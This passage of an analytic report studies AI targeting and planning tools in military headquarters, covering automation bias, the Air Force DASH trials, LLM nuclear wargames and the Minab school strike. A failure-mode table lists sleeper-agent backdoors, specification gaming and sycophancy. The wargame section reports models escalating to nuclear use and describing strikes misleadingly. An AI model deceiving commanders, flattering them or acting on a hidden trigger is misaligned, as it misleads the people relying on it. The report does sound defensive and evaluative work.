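Organisations can make these errors more or less likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without a human order in their most automatic mode.

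The Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgment. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong target.

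The crews also had an unusually hard job. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If Patriot had detected every attack, had every sortie in view and mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. Nearly one alarm in three would have been a friendly aircraft. The division could face the same problem if most of the trucks near the river belonged to farmers.

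Long quiet periods made it harder to stay alert. Breaking Defense quotes Major General Michael Vane describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The division's reviewers would instead get a new nomination every few minutes, but they too might have trouble noticing the one that mattered.

The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors take part in identifying each radar track on an Aegis ship, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But human control failed too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending.

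Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe this as the crew rejecting the system's output, but in the account by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters for training, because teaching people to trust a display would not help much if stress keeps them from reading it.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, which operator training alone would not have fixed, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a reboot. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not give it priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long.

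The comparison covers only a few accidents, and the two services had different missions, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to training. It does show that requiring a human to approve each shot may add little protection if doctrine and training discourage doubt, and that telling people to distrust the machine creates its own risks.

A commander can also accept a high error rate deliberately. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers using a system called Lavender had only seconds to review each target in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, better reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the threshold.

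### Remedies for a headquarters

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the Georgetown centre behind *Beyond Targeting*, recommends that commanders

- decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a tool;
- train operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations;
- recertify units regularly;
- appoint a "responsible AI officer" in each unit;
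- record the tool's flaws and its users' mistakes.

These recommendations are untested, but several would address the division's problem. The commander could limit nominations to the number that reviewers can check properly, which is 480 a day at 30 minutes each. If 3 percent of nominations were wrong and reviewers caught 80 percent of those errors, about three wrong targets a day would get through instead of 16. But the division would give up many real targets, and if the tool selected which 480 to show, the risk of omission errors would grow.

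Regular recertification makes sense because reviewers' vigilance changes. A reviewer who passes an examination in the first week may be approving nominations by habit in the fourth. The incident records should include rejected nominations that later proved correct, so that the division learns about under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. This is a good principle, but it requires enough staff. If the same 20 reviewers had to check each nomination at two stages, they would have 7.2 minutes per check instead of 14.4. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* also argues for checks beyond the human operator. Software in the division could hold back any nomination whose latest report was more than a week old, which would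 have stopped the warehouse nomination.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. They reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments, but CSET warns that large language models can produce made-up justifications and make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The original video and the date of each report would help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph about why the target is valid.

The tool could also withhold its label on one nomination in ten until the reviewer has written down what the picture shows. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that the most effective designs make people verify outputs independently. Withholding the label would take extra time, but it would reduce anchoring on those 100 nominations and let the division measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

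### What each red team would miss

An analytic red team would probably notice this weakness. One obvious key assumption is that the reviewers catch the model's errors, and in a premortem the team might well imagine a tired reviewer who approves everything. The team could also show the commander that the plan allows no time for thorough checks, and suggest making fewer nominations or hiding the label.

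A red team seldom measures how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. One member might guess 80 percent, another 50 and another 20, and they cannot settle by discussion which guess is right. If the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 3 percent are wrong, reviewers would approve 6, 15 or 24 wrong recommendations a day, depending on which guess is correct.

A technical red team could measure how many errors the reviewers catch, but it usually examines only the model's output. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, operational testers are responsible for that measurement.

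Testers could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting false targets among real nominations, but planting 50 in one day would more than double the usual number of errors and might make reviewers suspicious. Five a day for ten days would be more realistic. If the reviewers caught 25 of the 50, the true rate would probably lie between 36 and 64 percent, which would rule out the plan's figure of 80 percent. Most of the planted targets should be plausible, the reviewers should work at their battle pace, and the testers must make sure that no approved fake reaches the artillery.

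Planted nominations measure only commission errors. To test for omission errors, the team would have to park real bridging equipment where the tool could not detect it and check whether anyone on the staff asked for a patrol.

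## Errors in courses of action drafted by AI

The division's reviewers judge one target at a time, but its AI tool also drafts courses of action. An error in a course of action can direct the whole force at the wrong objective, even if every target on the list is genuine.

### How planning tools produce options

Planning tools use optimisers, language models or both. An optimiser uses a formula to score combinations of units, weapons and targets, and returns the highest-scoring ones. A language model writes a plan as text, based on patterns in its training data and any documents the staff give it.

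Optimisers have a longer history. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, which expands a human planner's sketch of a course of action into hundreds of supporting tasks, estimates losses on both sides and tests the plan against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous response. Newer tools also generate the initial course of action themselves. The planning software in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) searches for better starting positions and simulates the battle from each. It can run as an "anytime" algorithm, so it can give its best answer so far whenever the commander runs out of time.

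The simplest optimisers match weapons to targets. They maximise

expected score = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + v₃P₃ + …

where v is the value that the staff place on a target and P is the chance that at least one of the weapons sent against it destroys it. Suppose the division has two rockets. The staff value each of two enemy artillery batteries at 5 points, and a rocket has an 80 percent chance of destroying one. They value a bridging unit, hidden under trees, at 4 points, and a rocket has a 50 percent chance against it.

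| Use of the two rockets | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One at each battery | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| One at a battery, one at the bridging unit | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both at the same battery | 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 |
| Both at the bridging unit | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |

The tool recommends firing at both batteries, which is the right answer to the question that the staff asked.

### Where an error can enter

The stated objective may be wrong. The tool would fire at the bridging unit only if the staff valued it at more than 8 points. If the whole crossing depends on that unit, valuing it at 4 points is a serious mistake, and better software would not correct it.

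Constraints are limits on a plan, such as a weapon's range, an aircraft's fuel or a ban on striking near a hospital. An optimiser can violate any constraint that nobody entered. For example, a tool with no rule about cloud may recommend infrared-guided rockets on an overcast day, when cloud can block their seekers.

The data may be out of date or come from the wrong conditions. For example, the 80 percent figure might come from trials against guns in the open. If the true figure for dug-in guns were 30 percent, firing at both batteries would score 3, while splitting the rockets between a battery and the bridging unit would score 3.5 and become the better choice.

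The search may also miss the best option. If each of 20 weapons can be assigned to any of 50 targets, there are 50²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁴. A tool can't check these one by one, so it takes shortcuts, and a tool that stops early may return a mediocre plan that looks no different from a good one.

Finally, the written summary may mislead. "These strikes will silence the enemy's artillery" sounds certain, but the chance of destroying both batteries is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Even a true statement can mislead a commander who badly wants a particular answer. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, whom an oracle told that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. Croesus took this to mean the Persian empire and attacked, which led to the destruction of his own.

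All five errors can also occur in a language model's plan, where they are harder to locate. The objective and constraints reach the model as ordinary text, which it may misread, and there is no table of scores to inspect. Probasco and colleagues worry most about products that vendors advertise as all-purpose assistants that can analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a drone. They want users to limit such models to tasks on which they have been tested.

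Vendors mostly advertise speed. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes AI agents from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36 percent figure is the company's own and measures planning time, not the quality of the plans.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has published some of the few figures on the quality of courses of action drafted by AI. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each sprint normally covers one of the 52 decisions into which the Air Force divides command and control. Battle managers solve simulated problems without the tools and then with them. In these trials a "course of action" solves one tactical problem, so the results apply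 only loosely to a division's plan for a whole mission.

Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the trials, wrote most of the official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reported that in the first sprint, in April 2025, average decision time fell sevenfold and the machines made errors about as often as people did.

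DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again "on par with human performance".

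Major General Robert Claude represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the tools had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the tools' plans were not completely viable. The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. The tool failed to take the weather into account but invented nothing, so the error was not a hallucination in the usual sense, despite the headline.

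The official and press accounts of the plans' quality are compatible. If people and machines both get 30 percent of their options wrong, a crew that writes three options produces about one bad one, while a tool that writes 300 produces about 90. Official articles emphasised that the error rates were equal, while Claude was talking about the bad plans that somebody still had to find.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Claude's numbers imply that a tool delivered its set of options 120 times faster than people did. Breaking Defense's reporter calculated a figure of 400 by comparing options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the speedup at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure may include the time that people spent with the output, though he attributed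 the speedup to the machines. The claim of 30 times more options can't refer to ten options against three, so it presumably counts total output over a longer run.

### Ninety flawed options

With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a battle manager has 300 options for each problem. Henley reports that one vendor's recommendations were 70 percent valid. The Air Force has not said whether this was one of the two vendors that produced 6,000, so combining the figures is only an illustration:

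300 × (1 − 0.70) = 90 flawed options per problem.

Checking all 300 courses of action at a minute each would take five hours. In its request for proposals for the next trial, which BidNet Direct posted, the Air Force expected the tools to generate more courses of action than people could analyse by hand, and suggested displaying them as a network.

The tools in DASH 2 ranked their options by how well they fitted the commander's intent. Since a commander needs only one good option, a battle manager could read just the top ten. If flaws were unrelated to rank, about three of those ten would be flawed. But a missing constraint tends to make an option look better than it is. For example, a tool that does not account for cloud will overrate every infrared weapon. If flawed options were three times as likely as sound ones to reach the top ten, between five and six of the ten would be flawed.

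A single change to the same vendor's algorithm would have raised validity from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so at least two-thirds of the faults had the same cause. In the illustration, an engineer who found that cause would remove 60 of the 90 flawed options.

### DASH 3 and the question of who graded it

DASH 3, held in September 2025 with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain, required fuller plans that included routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with only 48 percent of the options from people, who took about 19 minutes.

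Ohlund explained much of the gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the battle managers problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but people forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97 percent result had also cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

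The comparison is therefore between the best of several well-prepared tools and people struggling with unfamiliar work. The Air Force gave no average for all the tools. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if people wrote only 60 options, the margin of error on their 48 percent would be about 13 points. But an experienced crew with familiar equipment could well have done much better.

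DASH 3 is also limited as a test because its simulation could not fully include the weather. The organisers instead announced events such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a fault in DASH 2 involved cloud, so the tools had fewer chances to repeat it in DASH 3. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, but a check for invented facts would not necessarily catch an omitted constraint.

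The Air Force does not seem to have said who graded the options in DASH 2 or DASH 3, or what rule they used. The Department of Defense's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to DASH 2, lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria but names no graders. The request for DASH 3 has the same list.

The best clue comes from an earlier trial, in September 2024. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, battle managers examined each company's solutions, and members of the team that sponsored the trial assessed them against the same four criteria. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time, said that a complete answer should not leave out options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". His wording is close to the later phrase "viable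 and tactically valid". In DASH 1, an "assessment team" compared the runs with and without the tools.

If DASH 3 worked the same way, people from the programme graded tools that the programme hoped to adopt, and they may have known which options came from a machine. Their grades could still be accurate, but a more convincing trial would mix the human and machine options, remove the labels and have at least two outside officers grade each option. The Air Force could then report how often the graders disagreed.

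In May 2026 the Air Force chained three decisions together, using AI tools from different companies. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six. The battle managers also served as "expert evaluators" of the tools' logic. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A Space Force member led the crew in the latest DASH experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports its findings on workload.

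Chaining AI tools makes accuracy more important, because each tool builds on the output of the one before. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 91 percent of the time. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. On the same assumptions, about two-thirds of plans would be free of errors after all 13 steps if nobody corrected mistakes along the way.

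### Feasible plans and wise plans

"Viable and tactically valid" describes a feasible plan, which the force could carry out with what it has. A wise plan must also serve the mission better than the alternatives, with sacrifices the commander is willing to make. The attack on the two batteries is feasible, but it is unwise if the enemy needs its bridges to cross and does not need its guns. None of the published DASH scores measures whether a plan is wise in this sense.

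Feasibility is easier to grade than predictions of how the enemy will react, because much of it depends on physical facts, such as whether a tanker carries enough fuel. Whether the enemy will postpone the crossing after losing two batteries depends on what the enemy's commander thinks. Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny for any tool whose predictions aren't based on well-understood physical laws, and cite research showing that few tactical models of that sort have ever been adequately validated.

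In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target is about to move, so an officer asks the AI for new strike options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The available munition has a larger blast radius, and the tool updates its estimate of civilian harm. The new option is feasible, but whether to use it or let the target escape is a moral and military judgment, and the officer asked the tool only for ways to strike.

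AI can also suggest good options that people would have missed. One battle manager in DASH 2 said he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed a sensor, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. People can use such suggestions most safely when they can judge the result. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses, where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like.

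### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied the judgment of language models mainly by having them play war games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the early studies, which date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

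Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

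Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

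Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of its six without. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about the same level in both conditions, so time pressure does not affect all models alike. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the effects of deadline and scenario cannot be completely separated.

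These results are weak evidence that a planning tool would recommend nuclear weapons to a headquarters. The models played the role of leaders who could win or lose, not advisers to a commander, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. A drafting tool with the same tendency might offer the division ten ways to fight at the river and never suggest giving up the bank to defend the ridge behind it.

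A summary can also hide what a plan involves. In one of the games, GPT-5.2 described a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might mask a real strike but still predicted restraint, and the opponent struck. When an AI-written plan lists a risk, staff officers should check that the plan also addresses it.

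### The failure modes in the IAPS memo

Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides failures into technical ones, in which an enemy compromises the tool or the tool pursues the wrong goal, and institutional ones, in which people use the tool badly. It lists data poisoning, misleading inputs and automation bias, along with several failures that directly affect how plans are drafted.

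| Failure mode | How it might appear at the river |
|---|---|
| Sleeper agent: a model with a backdoor | The tool drafts good plans until a certain unit's name appears |
| Specification gaming: training rewards something slightly different from the real aim | It prefers trucks, which drones can easily confirm, to hidden bridges |
| Goal misgeneralisation: a sound goal leads to bad choices in new conditions | It expects a crossing by the book, and the enemy uses civilian ferries |
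| Sycophancy: the model gives users the answer they want | It plays down civilian casualties in the commander's favourite option |
| Escalation: the model favours aggressive actions | It suggests strikes deep in enemy territory and ignores the political cost |
| Confirmation bias: people accept what they already expected | Staff who expect a northern crossing don't question a plan that assumes one |
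| Deskilling: people lose the ability to do the work themselves | Nobody can draft a plan when the tool goes down |

According to the memo, the technical failures have appeared in experiments and could plausibly affect military tools. The experiments are a reasonable basis for testing, but they do not show how often the failures occur in a real headquarters. The sleeper agents that the memo warns about are a particular problem for a technical red team, because research suggests that their hidden behaviour can survive adversarial red teaming.

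### What each red team would find

A technical red team could test the division's optimiser by breaking into the spreadsheet of weapon data, lowering the rockets' chance of hitting the batteries and watching the recommendation change. It could also look for missing constraints by running the same problem twice, once with clear skies and once with low cloud. If the tool ranked infrared weapons equally highly both times, it would be failing to account for the weather. A few dozen such pairs, each changing one condition, would probably reveal more than reading thousands of options.

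However, the team would not normally change the 4 points the staff gave the bridging unit, and would call the tool robust if the tool still recommended the two batteries under every attack.

An analytic red team is much more likely to ask who chose 4 points and why. It could also ask at what value the recommendation would change. The answer, 8 points, would give the commander something specific to decide.

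The analytic team's main difficulty is the number of options. Reviewing 6,000 of them at five minutes each would take 500 hours, or 83 hours for each of six members. A random sample helps with common flaws. If 20 percent of options share a flaw, a sample of 15 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. A flaw in 1 percent of options would require a sample of about 300 for similar odds. Reviewers also have to recognise the flaw, and three outsiders who know nothing about infrared seekers will probably miss the cloudy-day mistake.

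The team could save time by sorting the options by main idea before checking details. If all 300 are attacks on trucks and guns, the commander has 300 versions of one idea. The team can then ask the staff to draft an attack on the bridges and a withdrawal to the ridge, and compare both with the best of the 300.

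## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, American forces appear to have made the same kind of mistake as in the invented example of the warehouse full of refugees. A missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while US records still listed the building as part of a naval base. The fullest public reconstruction, the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, cites Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

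O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November. A general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of the command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. Because the Minab findings have not been released, what the public knows about the causes of the strike comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agencies.

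### How a school stayed on the target list

The building's history is the most certain part of the story, because anyone with satellite images can check it. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) compared images from different years and found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers also came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

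American records of the building were out of date. People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military. Officers at the command then used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Later reports agree, so this account is well supported, although they probably draw on the same investigation. Early accounts were less consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in which one person said the target list identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

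At least one analyst seems to have noticed the change. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that other staffs and agencies had not learned of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The analyst's note probably exists, since two news organisations reported it separately, but nobody has published it.

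The Decoder also reports that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. Newer images might not have saved the school unless somebody also looked at them and asked what the building was for.

### Warnings, pace and human approval

The most damaging claim is that commanders knew the data were old. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders approved the strikes after bypassing warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed this, so it is less certain than the outdated record. The claim is compatible with the official's statement to the Associated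 Press that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school, because commanders could have known that many records were old without knowing which ones were wrong.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that pace alone does not explain the error. Planners normally choose fixed buildings in advance, as deliberate targets. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but his sources were describing normal practice and could not say whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence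 official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greatly reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress had ordered in late 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased inquiry also cited reduced staffing. The cuts removed one chance to catch the mistake, but the target record was already wrong years earlier, and Bryant says the no-strike list was already out of date when he worked at the Pentagon.

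Finally, a human approved the strike. In every detailed account, commanders approve targets, and none describes a machine that fired by itself, which is consistent with Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision. The public does not know who approved the strike, how long they spent on the decision or whether they saw a warning about this record.

### What part AI played

People still dispute whether Maven nominated the school, partly because "nominated" could mean two things. Maven's software might have found the building in an image and proposed it as a new target, or it might have taken an existing record from the target database and put it on the strike list for the first day. No public evidence supports the first possibility, and the building's long history in American files makes it unlikely. The second is plausible, but nobody has published the system's logs, which should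 show how the record reached the list.

Early reports gave a large role to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) describes it as one part of a larger system, and Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents. A model in that role could have left the school out of a summary or repeated the military label, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

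Official accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, several outlets described the unreleased inquiry as more critical. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investigators had found a chain of failures, including compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. IBTimes UK's headline blamed AI, but its article lists reliance on Palantir's system alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. These accounts all describe the same inquiry, so their agreement adds little evidence.

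Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting alongside outdated intelligence and stale satellite imagery. All three could have contributed to the strike even if the software worked as designed. Software can display a wrong record exactly as someone entered it, and staff can trust the record because it appears on a modern screen.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. This is reasonable for software configured to look for changes, but software that only reads the target database would repeat the error faster than any human could.

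### What a technical red team would have found

No published account mentions an enemy attack on Maven or on the databases, so a technical red team would probably have missed the school, just as the division's team would miss the warehouse.

The team might even have counted it as a strength that the analyst's tool was not connected to the target database, because an attacker who got into the tool could not have used it to reach the target list. But the lack of a connection also prevented a correction from passing from the tool to the database.

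Testing how well Maven recognises objects would not have helped much. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad conditions, but the sky over Minab was clear that morning. The building was where the record placed it, and no account blames the strike on a failure to recognise an object.

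One kind of attack could have exposed the weakness by accident. Suppose the red team had labeled 20 schools and clinics as military in a copy of the target database, then counted how many reached the final strike list. If 18 did, the test would show that staff seldom checked the labels, so they would miss an old label as easily as a forged one. But the team would naturally recommend restricting who can edit the database. That would help keep an enemy out, although it wouldn't correct any old records and could make corrections slower.

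### What an analytic red team would have found

An analytic red team could have questioned the assumption that the target records were current and, within a day, rated it as unsupported. In 2020, Congress's auditors had reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. If Cohen's sources are right, the databases also carried warnings. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

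Finding the school itself would have been much harder, because a team that picked 50 of 1,000 targets at random would have had a 5 percent chance of including it. Random sampling is better at showing that a problem exists. If 20 of the 1,000 records had been similarly wrong, a sample of 50 would have had about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them.

A red team could have narrowed the search by asking which files the plan suddenly needed that nobody had had much reason to maintain. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had historically been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. President Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, so the naval files were a sensible place to start. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets were naval sites and that each took 30 minutes to check against recent images and public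 sources. Checking them all would take 50 hours, or a little over eight hours for each member of a six-person team.

The date of the newest evidence that the building was still military would have been more useful to the team than the date of the latest review. Staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, so the latest review date could have given false reassurance. There may have been no evidence from the previous decade that the school was still a military building.

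Even a perfect finding might not have changed the decision. If senior commanders did set aside warnings in their own databases, they could have set aside a red team's report too. Gerber's rule on written reasons would at least have made somebody write down that speed mattered more than checking the old records. If a named commander had also had to accept the risk for each outdated target separately, approving them all would have taken far more effort than dismissing one general warning, and commanders might have held back the oldest targets for a day or two.

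### Other checks for old records

The most direct remedy is to audit the data before a war starts. Checking 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, which 21 people could do in two 12-hour shifts each. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. These analysts have other work, and some targets would take much longer than 30 minutes, but checking the first day's full list seems possible.

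Software could do some of this work. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. Public information showed a school on the site, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A conflict should prompt a check rather than automatically remove the target, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could register an arms depot as a school.

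A no-strike list can protect a building even when its target record is wrong. If the school had been on one, software could have flagged that its address was also on the target list. This works only if the people who keep the no-strike list use their own sources and have time to update it. If they copied from the target database, the no-strike list would contain the same mistake. Optional target vetting is also unreliable, because a commander in a hurry can skip it. Requiring it for any record without recent evidence would focus the effort where it is most useful.

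Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats such checks as a legal duty. It argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The existence of simple checks supports this argument, although a court would also consider what the commanders knew and how much time they had.

Reviews after a strike can prevent later mistakes. American forces normally assess damage in three stages. Cohen reports that staff completed the first two within a week and found that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. Sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant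 to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

The delay matters because the bombing continued. If one target record in 1,000 had a similar error, the 13,000 targets of the first weeks would have included 13 such records. A warning to recheck former military buildings could have gone out before investigators decided who was to blame. Lewis similarly argues that a force that never assesses the results of its operations cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

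### Hindsight, earlier strikes and Somalia

The school's record is easy to single out now, but before the strike it was one of at least a thousand, and hundreds of others that were still correct may also have been flagged as out of date. Removing every flagged target would have protected the school but could also have spared many real military sites. Commanders can reasonably accept some risk from old data. The reported failure is that they accepted it for a whole set of targets without checking the ones where a mistake would kill the most civilians.

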